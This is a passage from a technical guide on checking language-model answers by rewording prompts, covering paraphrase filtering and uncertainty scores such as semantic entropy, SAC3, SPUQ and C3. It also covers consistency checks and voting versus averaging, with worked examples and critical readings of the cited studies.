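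The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation between models of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. A team that replaces its model therefore can't assume that the old model's fragile questions will be fragile for the new one. The pattern was more stable within one model. GPT-5.4's changes under different kinds of filler, such as nonsense and random web pages, had an average correlation of 0.37.

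Answers tended to change more on questions where the model was already uncertain (a rank correlation of 0.21), but its uncertainty did not predict whether the new answer was better or worse. If adding irrelevant text changes an answer, the change is therefore a modest sign that the model was uncertain and no reason to prefer the new answer.

Ordinary prose is riskier than nonsense as filler because it may be relevant to the question. Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that distracting facts in school mathematics problems affected both the steps that models chose and their arithmetic. In the bakery problem, adding "The shop next door sells 50 pies a day" should not matter, but adding "The bakery also delivers 10 loaves every Sunday" changes the right answer to 760.

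### Generating and filtering paraphrases

Faghih and colleagues used the following procedure to produce the paraphrases behind their measurements:

1. **Generate.** GPT-4.1 mini rewrites the question following one cue. Some cues concern structure, such as reordering the clauses or switching between active and passive. Others ask for a tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive. The prompt forbids any change of meaning.
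2. **Reject near-copies.** A program counts the words that the two texts share and divides by the length of the shorter text. It rejects the variant if the result is 0.8 or more.
3. **Judge equivalence.** GPT-4.1 mini answers yes or no to whether the variant has the same intent and meaning, with no constraint added or removed.
4. **Test entailment in both directions.** One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A small classifier scores how well the original entails the variant and the variant entails the original. Both scores must reach 0.75.

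Suppose the generator turns the bakery problem into "A bakery has daily sales of 30 loaves. How many will it sell over four weeks?" This variant omits the Sunday closing, which changes the correct answer to 30 × 28 = 840. It shares ten of its 16 words with the original question, an overlap of 0.63, so it passes step 2. The judge in step 3 should reject it because a constraint is missing.

If the judge misses this, step 4 may still catch it. The original implies everything in the variant, so that direction may well pass. But the variant doesn't imply that the bakery closes on Sundays, so the reverse direction should fail. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives an example of the same asymmetry. If my chihuahua is sick, my dog is sick, but a sick dog need not be a chihuahua.

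If the team uses a variant that has lost a clause, a model that answers 720 to the original and 840 to the variant is right both times, and the team flags a correct answer as unreliable. If several variants lose the same clause, a vote may replace the correct 720 with 840.

Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent texts. Keeping only the variants whose embeddings are closest to the original's would tend to keep some that change the question and discard others that don't. Xie and colleagues found that hedges such as "roughly" moved the embedding by only 0.07 on average, while typing errors and odd spacing moved it by 0.36. Yet the answer to "how mnay loaves" is still 720, while "roughly how many loaves" would also allow 700.

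To test the four steps, five people looked at about 1,250 pairs of questions and decided whether both questions in each pair asked exactly the same thing. They agreed with the automatic procedure on 98.0% of the pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K. Word problems contain more conditions than short factual questions, so a rewrite has more chances to leave one out. GPT-4.1 mini also judged its own paraphrases, and it may overlook the same details when judging as when writing. When Faghih and colleagues required a second model to agree, the figure for GSM8K rose to about 97.7%.

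They report that their conclusions survived the stricter filter. That holds for weak models. With GPT-5 as the second judge, Qwen-3 0.6B's mismatch rate on GSM8K rose from 17.7% to 18.8%. But GPT-4.1's rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1 mini's fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. Each drop amounts to only about a dozen questions, but the drops suggest that meaning drift caused a good part of the little inconsistency that strong models seemed to show on these problems.

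### Variety against faithfulness

The safest variant is an exact copy, which tests nothing but sampling noise. The further a variant moves from the original wording, the more it can reveal and the likelier it is to ask something else. Wang and colleagues tested this trade-off with GPT-4o mini on mathematics and programming problems. They added five kinds of text to the prompt, in order of increasing closeness to the question:

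- suggestions for flavouring cakes
- general advice on studying or solving problems
- an idea for solving the problem at hand, such as using Pythagoras's theorem
- a rephrasing of the question
- the question again, word for word

The cake suggestions and the verbatim repetition did not help and sometimes hurt. Performance rose towards the middle of the list, peaked with the solution ideas and fell again for rephrasings.

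The measure was success in at least one of 40 attempts, not the accuracy of a vote or of a typical answer. Variety helps on this measure even if the average attempt gets no better. For example, two attempts with a 30% chance of success each will both fail 49% of the time. If one has a 50% chance and the other 10%, the average is the same, but they will both fail only 45% of the time. In a separate test with majority voting, Wang and colleagues found no consistent gain from variety.

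Their theory puts the trade-off in one expression. The advantage of varied prompts over $N$ attempts grows at least in proportion to

$$\frac{\mu^2 N}{1+\epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is how much the logarithm of the failure rate varies between variants and $\epsilon$ is the loss of quality from using a variant instead of the original. Near-copies have a $\mu$ close to zero. Wang and colleagues blame the failure of unrelated text on a large $\epsilon$, but they also assume that $\epsilon$ is below 1, so it can at most halve the gain. More likely, cake suggestions also have a small $\mu$, because they hardly affect how the model goes about the problem.

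A solution idea also differs from a paraphrase because it adds information, and a wrong idea could push every answer in the same wrong direction. GPT-4o mini solved more problems when the ideas came from a stronger model, so part of the benefit probably came from that model's help rather than from variety. Such hints make it harder to tell whether rewording alone would change an answer.

The trade-off also depends on which model writes the paraphrases. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several models on TruthfulQA questions in *Hallucination-R1*. Qwen3-4B kept the meaning in 98% of cases, but mostly by near-copying, with a variety score of 0.40. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.90 for variety but kept the meaning in only 65% of cases. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B did well on both measures, each keeping the meaning in 96% of cases and scoring almost 0.9 for variety. DeepSeek-V3 also judged whether the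 meaning was kept, so its own score for meaning may be too high.

### How many variants, and who should write them

Using more variants catches more unstable answers, but it also makes it more likely that at least one variant has drifted in meaning. Suppose a model gives a different answer under 20% of all possible wordings of a question. The table shows how likely a set of variants is to include at least one of those wordings, and how likely it is to include at least one that has drifted. The drift rates of 2% and 8% are close to the best and worst results of the human check, if every disagreement in that check was a case of drift. The calculation assumes that variants are independent.

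| Variants | Finds the instability | Contains drift, at 2% per variant | Contains drift, at 8% per variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 4% | 15% |
| 4 | 59% | 8% | 28% |
| 8 | 83% | 15% | 49% |
| 16 | 97% | 28% | 74% |

Four variants are a reasonable start for short factual questions, or eight if the filters are good and the budget covers the extra calls. For long word problems, spending money on a second judge will often help more than spending it on more variants. The last two columns overstate the harm, because some variants that drift in meaning still have the same right answer.

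A person should write the variants of the shared instruction, since there are few of them and each affects every question. A strong model can paraphrase the questions and a different model can judge the paraphrases, while a person reads a sample of perhaps 100. Letting the fixed model paraphrase its own questions is convenient, particularly if the data must stay on site. But if it misreads a question, it may write the misreading into every variant, and its answers will then agree because the variants share that error.

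Using several models to write prompt variants may work better than using one. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini solved 73 of 100 mathematics problems at least once in 100 attempts with the plain prompt, 76 with its own solution ideas, and 79 with ideas from a pool of four models. Requesting 10 or 50 ideas at once also solved more problems for the same number of tokens than requesting them separately. Both results concern solution ideas, so they may not fully apply to paraphrases.

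Yu and colleagues trained a small model to write paraphrases that cause errors. Of the TruthfulQA questions that GPT-5 answered correctly in their original form, it got 14.6% wrong under at least one of five such paraphrases, counting only paraphrases that the judge accepted as equivalent. These paraphrases are good for stress-testing a model before use but a poor choice for routine checking, because in each of these cases the check would have flagged a correct answer.

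## Using disagreement between variants as a warning

Once the team with 1,000 questions has variants that it trusts, it can use them to decide which answers to accept. The check has five steps:

1. Put the original question and its variants to the model, and keep the answer to the original as the candidate.
2. Sort the answers into groups that mean the same thing.
3. Compute a score from the way the answers split.
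4. Compare the score with a threshold chosen earlier on questions with known answers.
5. Accept the candidate if the score is below the threshold. Otherwise withhold it, pass it to a person or a stronger model, or ask again in a way that takes more effort.

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tried the last of these options. They ran each prompt five times and, when the answers varied too much, ran it once more with an instruction to reason step by step. This was about as accurate as using step-by-step reasoning for every prompt, and it used fewer tokens.

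### Grouping answers by meaning

A program can compare numbers and multiple-choice letters directly once it treats 26 and 26.00 as equal. Free text is harder to compare because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Suppose five prompts about the capital of Australia return "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Sydney, I think". A program that compares the exact text counts five different answers instead of two.

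The usual solution is an entailment classifier, like the one that filtered paraphrases in the previous section. It puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. The program should attach the question to each answer first, because "Canberra" alone is not a claim.

Entropy then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If $N$ answers fall into groups $C_1, \dots, C_K$, the semantic entropy is

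$$SE = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{|C_k|}{N}$$

This is the sensitivity measure of Errica and colleagues without the division by $\ln C$, since nobody knows in advance how many groups free text will produce. In the example, three answers mean Canberra and two mean Sydney, so

$$SE = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.67$$

Without grouping, the result would be $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, the highest possible value for five answers. A split of four to one gives 0.50, and full agreement gives 0.

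Entropy measures how much the answers to a question vary, not how many variants disagree with the candidate answer. If the original prompt returns "Sydney" and all four variants return "Canberra", the entropy is 0.50. It is also 0.50 if the original returns "Canberra" and only one variant differs. The team wants to know whether the answer in its database is safe, so the share of variants that disagree with the original is a better score. That share is 100% in the first case and 25% in the second.

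### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the team asks each question in its original wording and in four variants, and 200 of the 1,000 original answers are wrong. It flags an answer if at least two variants disagree with it. This catches 60% of the wrong answers but also flags 20% of the right ones. The team flags 120 wrong answers and 160 right ones, so 43% of the 280 flagged answers are wrong. It accepts the other 720, of which 80 (11%) are still wrong.

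The table compares this rule with three others. All the figures are invented.

| Flag if at least | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Answers accepted | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 variant disagrees | 150 | 320 | 32% | 530 | 50 (9%) |
| 2 variants disagree | 120 | 160 | 43% | 720 | 80 (11%) |
| 3 variants disagree | 75 | 60 | 56% | 865 | 125 (14%) |
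| 4 variants disagree | 35 | 15 | 70% | 950 | 165 (17%) |

If the team flags an answer on a single disagreement, it has to check 190 more answers and finds 30 more errors. That is about one error for every six extra checks, compared with one for every 2.3 checks under the two-variant rule. The stricter rule is worthwhile if leaving an error in the database is worse than doing about six extra checks. No threshold in the table catches the last 50 errors, because all four variants agree with the wrong answer.

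The same check produces a larger share of false alarms on a more accurate model. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong and the rates of 60% and 20% still held, the team would flag 30 wrong answers and 190 right ones, so about 86% of its flags would be false alarms.

Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, which does not depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The invented check in the table has an AUROC of 0.74, which is fairly typical of real checks.

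A team with few reviewers may care more about how a detector performs when few right answers are flagged. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports how many wrong answers a detector catches under limits on the share of right answers it may flag, ranging from 1% to 15%.

### SAC3: reworded questions and a second model

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from a weakness of repeated sampling, which is that a model can repeat the same mistake. In the paper's example, a model wrongly answers that 3691 is not prime, gives false divisors, and does the same when asked the same question again. But it answers correctly when asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" or "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?"

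Their method, SAC3, works as follows:

1. A model writes ten rewordings of the question, and a further prompt filters out any that changed the meaning.
2. The model under test answers each rewording once.
3. A second model answers the original question and the rewordings.
4. A language model judges whether each new question and answer, taken together, mean the same as the original question and answer. A match scores 0 and a mismatch scores 1.
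5. The program averages the mismatches and adds up the averages.

Step 4 compares whole question-and-answer pairs because opposite answers can express the same claim. For example, answering "No" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with answering "Yes" to "Does 3691 have any other factors?"

The final score is

$$Z = Z_Q + \lambda\,(Z_M + Z_{QM})$$

where $Z_Q$ is the average mismatch for the rewordings, $Z_M$ is the second model's mismatch on the original question, and $Z_{QM}$ is its average mismatch on the rewordings. The weight $\lambda$ reflects how far the user trusts the second model and is normally 1. If eight of the ten rewordings contradict the original answer, and the second model contradicts it on the original question and on nine rewordings, the score is 0.8 + 1 + 0.9 = 2.7 out of 3.

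The researchers tested SAC3 on GPT-3.5 with four sets of questions. The first is about whether a number is prime, and the second is about whether a US state ever had a senator who attended a certain college. The third, HotpotQA, has questions that require combining several facts, and the fourth, NQ-open, has a wide range of factual questions. The table gives AUROC.

| Basis of the score | Primes | Senators | HotpotQA | NQ-open |
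|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten repeats of the original | 0.659 | 0.561 | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Ten rewordings | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Second model, Guanaco-33B | not given | not given | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Rewordings and second model | not given | not given | 0.870 | 0.772 |

The near-perfect results for primes and senators are weaker evidence than they look, because the right answer never varied within either set. Every number in the first set was prime, and the right answer to every senator question was "No". For the primes, the researchers supplied the wrong answers themselves by writing "No", so a model that replied "yes, it is prime" to every rewording would have scored perfectly without being able to tell primes from other numbers.

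HotpotQA and NQ-open are a better test because GPT-3.5 produced the answers and people marked them. Rewording raised AUROC by about 0.07 on both, though each set had only 250 examples. The gains were similar, between 0.05 and 0.08, when GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were tested. More than five rewordings added little, and Zhang and colleagues suggest two to four for everyday use.

The second model helped considerably on HotpotQA but not on NQ-open. On a version of the senator test that contained only wrong answers, rewording alone caught 97% of them, but adding the second model reduced this to about 85%, because both small models the researchers tried often declined to answer. A second model is therefore worth adding only if it can answer questions on the subject.

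### SPUQ: rewording combined with random sampling

A team may also want a score that it can read as a probability, so that answers scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed *SPUQ* to produce such a score. It changes the prompt and usually also raises the temperature, so that both wording sensitivity and sampling noise affect the score. The change to the prompt can be a paraphrase, meaningless extra characters such as blank lines, or a different general instruction, such as "You are a friendly assistant".

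Let $x_0$ be the original prompt and $y_0$ its answer, and let $x_1, \dots, x_k$ be the variants and $y_1, \dots, y_k$ their answers. The confidence in the original answer is

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s(y_0, y_i)\, s(x_0, x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s(x_0, x_i)}$$

where $s$ measures the similarity of two texts. For yes-or-no questions, $s(y_0, y_i)$ is simply 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't.

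One of the test questions was whether Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar. GPT-3 answered "No" with a probability of 92%, which is wrong because Jay-Z is older. Repeating the prompt would mostly have produced "No" again. Four paraphrases produced two answers of "Yes" and two of "No", so the confidence fell to 50%.

The weights $s(x_0, x_i)$ reduce the influence of paraphrases that differ greatly from the original, but they only partly protect against meaning drift, as the "roughly" example in the previous section shows.

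Gao and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into bins by confidence. If the answers in one bin have a confidence of 0.9 but only 60% are right, the gap is 0.3. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of PaLM 2 on four sets of questions. SPUQ reduced the error by 30% to 70% compared with the alternatives, and by half on average. On a summarisation task with ChatGPT, the error was 0.406 for plain repeated sampling and 0.209 for SPUQ. The benefit levelled off at about five variants.

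Part of this improvement may have little to do with detecting errors. A higher temperature makes all answers vary more, which lowers confidence in both right and wrong answers. If a model is overconfident, that alone reduces the calibration error, even if the score gets no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But SPUQ's confidence also had the strongest correlation with accuracy in most of the tests, so the separation probably improved somewhat.

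### A check that needs only one extra answer

Checking an answer with ten rewordings and a second model takes a lot of computation. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, use one additional answer. They ask the question normally, then ask it again and have the model continue an answer that starts with "I am not sure but it could be". An entailment classifier compares the two answers, and the warning score is its contradiction score minus its entailment score.

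In a preliminary study with GPT-3, people compared the answers by hand. On NQ-open, the added phrase changed 57% of the wrong answers but only 10% of the right ones. On HotpotQA, it changed 55% of the wrong answers and 12% of the right ones. The next table shows the AUROC of the automatic score and two alternatives on larger sets.

| Basis of the score | HotpotQA | NQ-open |
|---|---|---|
| "I am not sure but it could be" | 0.727 | 0.741 |
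| "It must be" | 0.746 | 0.723 |
| Eight repeats of the original (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.730 | 0.681 |
| The model's own token probabilities | 0.739 | 0.680 |

One extra answer did about as well as eight repeats on HotpotQA and better on NQ-open. The expression of doubt does not seem to matter, since "It must be" worked equally well overall. Either phrase probably acts as an ordinary perturbation that changes low-confidence answers. Joo and colleagues tested only GPT-3, and the method needs an interface that lets the user write the first words of the answer.

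### Results on recent models

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 detectors under the same conditions. The models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The open-ended questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA, 500 from each. Detectors that needed several answers generally received five. The table shows results for some of the detectors, averaged over all models and question sets.

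| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model reasons, answers and states its confidence | 0.722 |
| Semantic entropy over repeats | 0.761 |
| The model lists several candidate answers with probabilities | 0.771 |
| SPUQ | 0.776 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares the candidate with repeats | 0.783 |
| The list of candidates, averaged over five repeats | 0.825 |
| SteerConf | 0.826 |

SPUQ ranks in the middle of the methods compared. A single prompt that asks for a list of candidate answers with probabilities does almost as well with a fraction of the computation. The probabilities must include one for "none of the above" and add up to 1.

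SteerConf, at the bottom of the table, also varies the prompt, keeping the question but telling the model to be more or less cautious about its confidence. The score is the product of three numbers: the average stated confidence $\mu$, a term $1/(1 + \sigma/\mu)$ that falls as the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the confidence figures rises, and the share of prompts that give the most common answer. Suppose five prompts return confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and four of the answers agree. Then $\mu = 0.76$, $\sigma \approx 0.10$ and the score is $0.76 \times 0.88 \times 0.8 \approx 0.54$. A team that already generates five answers can request a confidence figure with each at little extra cost.

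The results differed between models, which the averages don't show. The comparison included nine methods that only repeat the prompt and two that reword it, SPUQ and Inverse-Entropy. Both rewording methods had a higher average AUROC than the other nine on GPT-5-mini, but they came last on Qwen3-4B, the smallest model. Strong models may repeat their mistakes so consistently that repeating the prompt reveals little, while a small model's answers may already vary enough without rewording. The evidence for this is weak, because GPT-5-mini made only about 25 errors on the 500 CoQA questions and some of the differences between methods are tiny.

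Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) found no advantage for paraphrases over repeats in *Is This Your Final Answer?*. Averaged over 16 models, agreement between paraphrases had a slightly lower AUROC than agreement between repeats on all six benchmarks, by 0.01 to 0.03. They suggest that some paraphrases changed the meaning. SAC3 had shown a gain of 0.07, but on older models and after filtering its rewordings. Whether rewording beats repetition seems to depend on the model and the quality of the variants, so a team would need to compare the two on its own questions.

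Their own method, C3, puts a neutral sentence on the same topic in front of the question instead of paraphrasing it. For example, the question of which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019 follows a remark that artists can release an EP at any point in their careers. The score depends on how much the distribution of answers shifts between the plain question and the versions with an added sentence.

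| Benchmark | Repeats | Paraphrases | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |

C3 also came first on the other two benchmarks. It used 30 answers with the added sentences and 30 without, which is too many for most routine work. Under its definition, a model that guesses at random in both conditions can look reliable, because it shows no real shift. A team that adopts the idea should also count the disagreements within each set of answers.

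A detector can also fail at the grouping step. Pawar and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 each question ten times, or 20 times for reading cheques, and grouped answers with similar embeddings. Semantic entropy was a poor detector on all seven of their datasets, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62. Another score used the same similarities without grouping the answers. It reached 0.77 on handwritten cheques and 0.75 on financial summaries, compared with 0.50 and 0.49 for entropy. The grouping probably merged answers that differed in one figure or name. For amounts, dates and names, extracting the value and comparing it exactly is safer.

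On tasks with short, definite answers, counting how often each answer appears is enough to measure disagreement. Arana and colleagues found that the entropy of five repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.64 for GPT-4o. The AUROC varied more by task than by model. It was 0.96 for detecting broken formatting rules, but only 0.68 on word problems and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions.

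### Variants that should change the answer

All the checks so far look for answers that change when they should stay the same. A team can also alter the question so that the right answer must change, and check whether the model's answer changes too. Suppose a model ignores the closing day of the bakery that sells 30 loaves a day and closes on Sundays, and answers 840 to every paraphrase. The answers agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The team then asks about a bakery that closes on Sundays and Mondays. The right answer falls from 720 to 600, but the model still returns 840. The team can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing either right answer, because an extra closing day must reduce sales.

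Ahn and Yin tested a variant of this kind for multiple-choice questions. They asked a model which of several options were correct, and then which were incorrect. Each option should appear in exactly one of the two lists. One question asked for the largest whole number $n$ such that $101 \times n^2$ is at most 10,000, with the options 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. GPT-4 correctly chose 9, but then listed 9, 10 and 11 as incorrect.

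Their score compares the options that the model calls correct with those left over after removing the ones it calls incorrect:

$$\text{PRIN} = 1 - F_1(A_{\text{direct}},\; A \setminus A_{\text{reverse}})$$

PRIN stands for Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency, and $A$ is the set of all options. $F_1$ is twice the number of options the two sets share, divided by the sum of their sizes. In the example, the direct question gives {9} and the reverse question leaves {7, 8}. These sets share no options, so $F_1$ is 0 and PRIN is 1. If GPT-4 had listed 7, 8 and 10 as incorrect, the reverse question would have left {9, 11}, so $F_1$ would be 2/3 and PRIN 1/3.

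Across three sets of mathematical questions, PRIN averaged 0.40 for GPT-4, 0.60 for Qwen2.5-72B, 0.73 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.80 for Llama-3-8B. These values are too high for a useful alarm. On MathQA, one of the three sets, GPT-4's PRIN was 0.39. No question can score above 1, so at least 39% of the questions showed some conflict. But GPT-4 got only about 27% of them wrong when it reasoned step by step, which suggests that many conflicts involved a right answer.

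Much of the inconsistency seems to come from the word "incorrect". Across the six models that Ahn and Yin tested, PRIN correlated at 0.67 with errors on a separate reading test about negation. Reminding GPT-4 that incorrect options are those that differ from the correct ones lowered its PRIN score. Without such a reminder, a team will partly be measuring how well the model handles negation.

With strong models, the pair of questions can also help select an answer. Ahn and Yin kept the options that passed both ways of asking. GPT-4's accuracy on MathQA was 82.0% with this method and 79.5% with a majority vote over repeats. For GPT-4o, the figures were 86.6% and 85.3%. Llama-3-8B gained almost nothing on MathQA and did slightly worse than the vote on the other two sets.

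### Checking forecasts before the outcome

Checks of this kind suit forecasts, because nobody can look up the right answer yet. If a model gives probabilities for related events, the laws of probability limit which combinations of answers are consistent. In the table below, $A$ is the event that a parliament passes a certain bill this year, and $B$ is the event that a court upholds it.

| Rule | Answers that break it |
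|---|---|
| $P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$ | 70% that the bill passes, 45% that it does not |
| An event is at least as likely by a later date | 40% that it passes by June, 35% by December |
| $P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$ | 30% that it passes, 35% that it passes and the court upholds it |
| $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \text{ given } A)$ | 60% that it passes, 50% that the court upholds it if so, 40% for both |

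The size of the violation can serve as the warning score. In the first row, the probabilities add up to 115%, so at least one of them is 7.5 points or more away from the true probability. If these probabilities set the prices of two tickets, one paying $1 if the bill passes and the other paying $1 if it does not, someone who bought both would spend $1.15 and always get back $1.

Small violations may be sampling noise, so the team should first repeat each question to measure how much a single probability varies. It should also use several rules together, because a model can satisfy one of them with uninformative answers. For example, a model that answers 50% to everything passes the first three checks in the table but fails the fourth, where 50% times 50% should give 25%.

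## Combining the answers by vote or average

Someone has to review each flagged answer or leave the entry blank. The team with 1,000 questions may prefer to combine the five answers it has already collected for each question into one and store that.

The best way to combine answers depends on whether an answer can be nearly right. A majority vote suits names, dates, multiple-choice letters and exact numbers. If four prompts about the bakery return 720 and one returns 840, the vote gives 720. The average would be 744, which is wrong and which no prompt produced. An average suits ratings, estimates and probabilities, because a vote would discard the small differences between them.

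Averaging probabilities comes with a guarantee. Let $p_1, \dots, p_k$ be the probabilities from $k$ wordings and $\bar p$ their average, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then

$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (p_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

When several wordings of a question each give a probability, the squared error of the average probability equals the wordings' average squared error minus the variance of their probabilities. Suppose five wordings give 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 for an event that then happens. Their average squared error is 0.11 and the variance is 0.02, so the squared error of the average probability, 0.7, is 0.09. Averaging therefore never gives a larger squared error than the wordings have on average, whereas a vote can be less accurate than the wordings are on average. Averaging can still do worse than the best wording,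 which may be the original, and it can't remove an error that all the wordings share.

### When a vote helps

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability $p$, independently each time. A vote of five is right if at least three answers are right:

$$P = \sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{5-j}$$

| Chance that one answer is right | Vote of 5 | Vote of 15 |
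|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.6% |

A vote amplifies whatever the model already tends to answer. If the model has a 60% chance of being right on half the questions and a 40% chance on the other half, accuracy is 50% with one, five or fifteen votes, because the gains on the first half cancel the losses on the second.

Voting works better when there are many possible wrong answers. If each answer has a 40% chance of being right and no two wrong answers are ever the same, two right answers out of five are enough to win. The vote is then right 66% of the time, compared with 32% when all the wrong answers agree. Voting therefore helps more with arithmetic slips, which tend to produce different wrong answers, than with a popular misconception, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, which produces the same wrong answer repeatedly.

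The team's model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. If it had an 80% chance on every question, a vote of five would get 942 right. But suppose it has a 95% chance on 750 easier questions and a 35% chance on the other 250, and each question has one tempting wrong answer. With one answer per question, it still gets 800 right on average. Voting raises the easier group from about 712 to 749 and lowers the harder group from about 88 to 59. The total is 808, a gain of eight right answers from 4,000 extra calls.

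### How many votes five answers are worth

In this example, one wrong answer to a question makes another wrong answer to the same question more likely. A correlation $r$ between the answers measures this tendency across the whole set. If $k$ quantities each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1 + (k-1)r\big)$$

For independent quantities it would be $\sigma^2/k$. Averaging $k$ correlated answers therefore removes as much noise as averaging this many independent ones:

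$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

| Correlation | 5 answers | 10 answers | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Correctness is correlated at 0.42 across the team's five answers, so together they are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. The formula behind this estimate is exact for averages but only a rough guide for votes. It gives the amount of noise the extra answers remove, but a vote can still settle on the wrong answer even when all the noise is gone.

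Rewording the prompt can lower the correlation between answers. Voting over repeated runs of one prompt selects the answer the model gives most often under that wording, even if the wording happens to work badly, while voting over paraphrases selects the answer it gives most often across wordings. Voting over paraphrases is better only if rewording moves the right answer into first place more often than out of it, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

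### Forty reasoning paths, one wording or eight

*Paraphrase and Solve* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of combining answers to mathematics problems. The first, self-consistency, has the model write 40 step-by-step solutions to each problem and takes the most common final answer. The second, the paper's own Self-Consistency over Paraphrases, has the model paraphrase the problem and divides a total of 40 solutions among the paraphrases. Keeping the total at 40 separates the effect of varied wording from the effect of more votes.

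In a preliminary test with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, 11.7% of paraphrases raised the share of correct paths by more than 25 percentage points, and 13% lowered it by more than 25 points. Some of these shifts seem to come from changes in meaning. In one problem, Jenna has four roommates, and the question is how much each roommate pays towards the electricity in a year. With this wording, most paths divided the bill by four. In the paraphrase, Jenna shares the apartment with four other people, which makes it clearer that five people pay, and the right answer then won the vote. In another problem, a boy buys two cupcakes for each of 27 people. The paraphrase omits the number two, and the winning answer changed from 54 to 27. The method had no step for rejecting paraphrases that changed the meaning.

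The table shows GPT-3.5's percentage accuracy with plain paraphrases. AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems, MATH contains competition problems, and the MMLU questions come from that benchmark's mathematics subjects.

| 40 paths spread over | GSM8K | AQuA | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original wording | 76.3 | 66.9 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| One paraphrase | 72.2 | 63.4 | 55.0 | 48.4 |
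| Eight paraphrases | 79.3 | 68.1 | 59.5 | 55.6 |

Replacing the original with one paraphrase lowered scores by about four points on every benchmark. Spreading the paths over eight paraphrases recovered the loss and added between 0.5 and 3 points.

These gains are small for the size of the samples. The researchers drew 300 GSM8K problems, so the rise from 76.3% to 79.3% means 238 correct answers instead of 229. They also report using 300 MATH problems, but 59.5% of 300 is not a whole number. The MATH percentages fit a sample of 200, which would make the gain one problem.

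Zhou and colleagues put more weight on "hard" problems, those for which at most half of the original 40 paths were right. On these, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 24.5% to 39.4%, compared with a gain of three points across all problems. But this selection favours the new method. On every problem outside the hard group, more than half of the original paths were right, so the original vote was right and the paraphrases could not improve on it. The hard group also includes problems on which the original prompt did worse than usual by chance. A problem on which 55% of paths are right in the long run will have 20 or fewer right paths out of 40 about three times in ten. A second run of the original prompt would probably get some of these problems right too. A fair test would use one run of the original prompt to select the hard problems and compare the paraphrases with a second run.

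The published percentages imply that right answers rose from 23 to 37 among the 94 hard problems and fell from 206 to 201 among the other 206. If no hard problem changed from right to wrong, the paraphrases gained 14 problems and lost 5. Nineteen coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 6% of the time. If some hard problems did change from right to wrong, the evidence for an overall gain is weaker still.

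The direction of the results is more convincing than their size. Eight plain paraphrases beat the original wording on all four benchmarks for both GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023. Greater randomness doesn't seem to explain this, since raising the temperature from 0.7 to 0.9 or 1 did not improve overall accuracy in a small test. However, variety can't be the main cause of Llama-2's largest gain, from 10.5% to 28.1% on MATH, because a single paraphrase had already raised accuracy to 24.6%.

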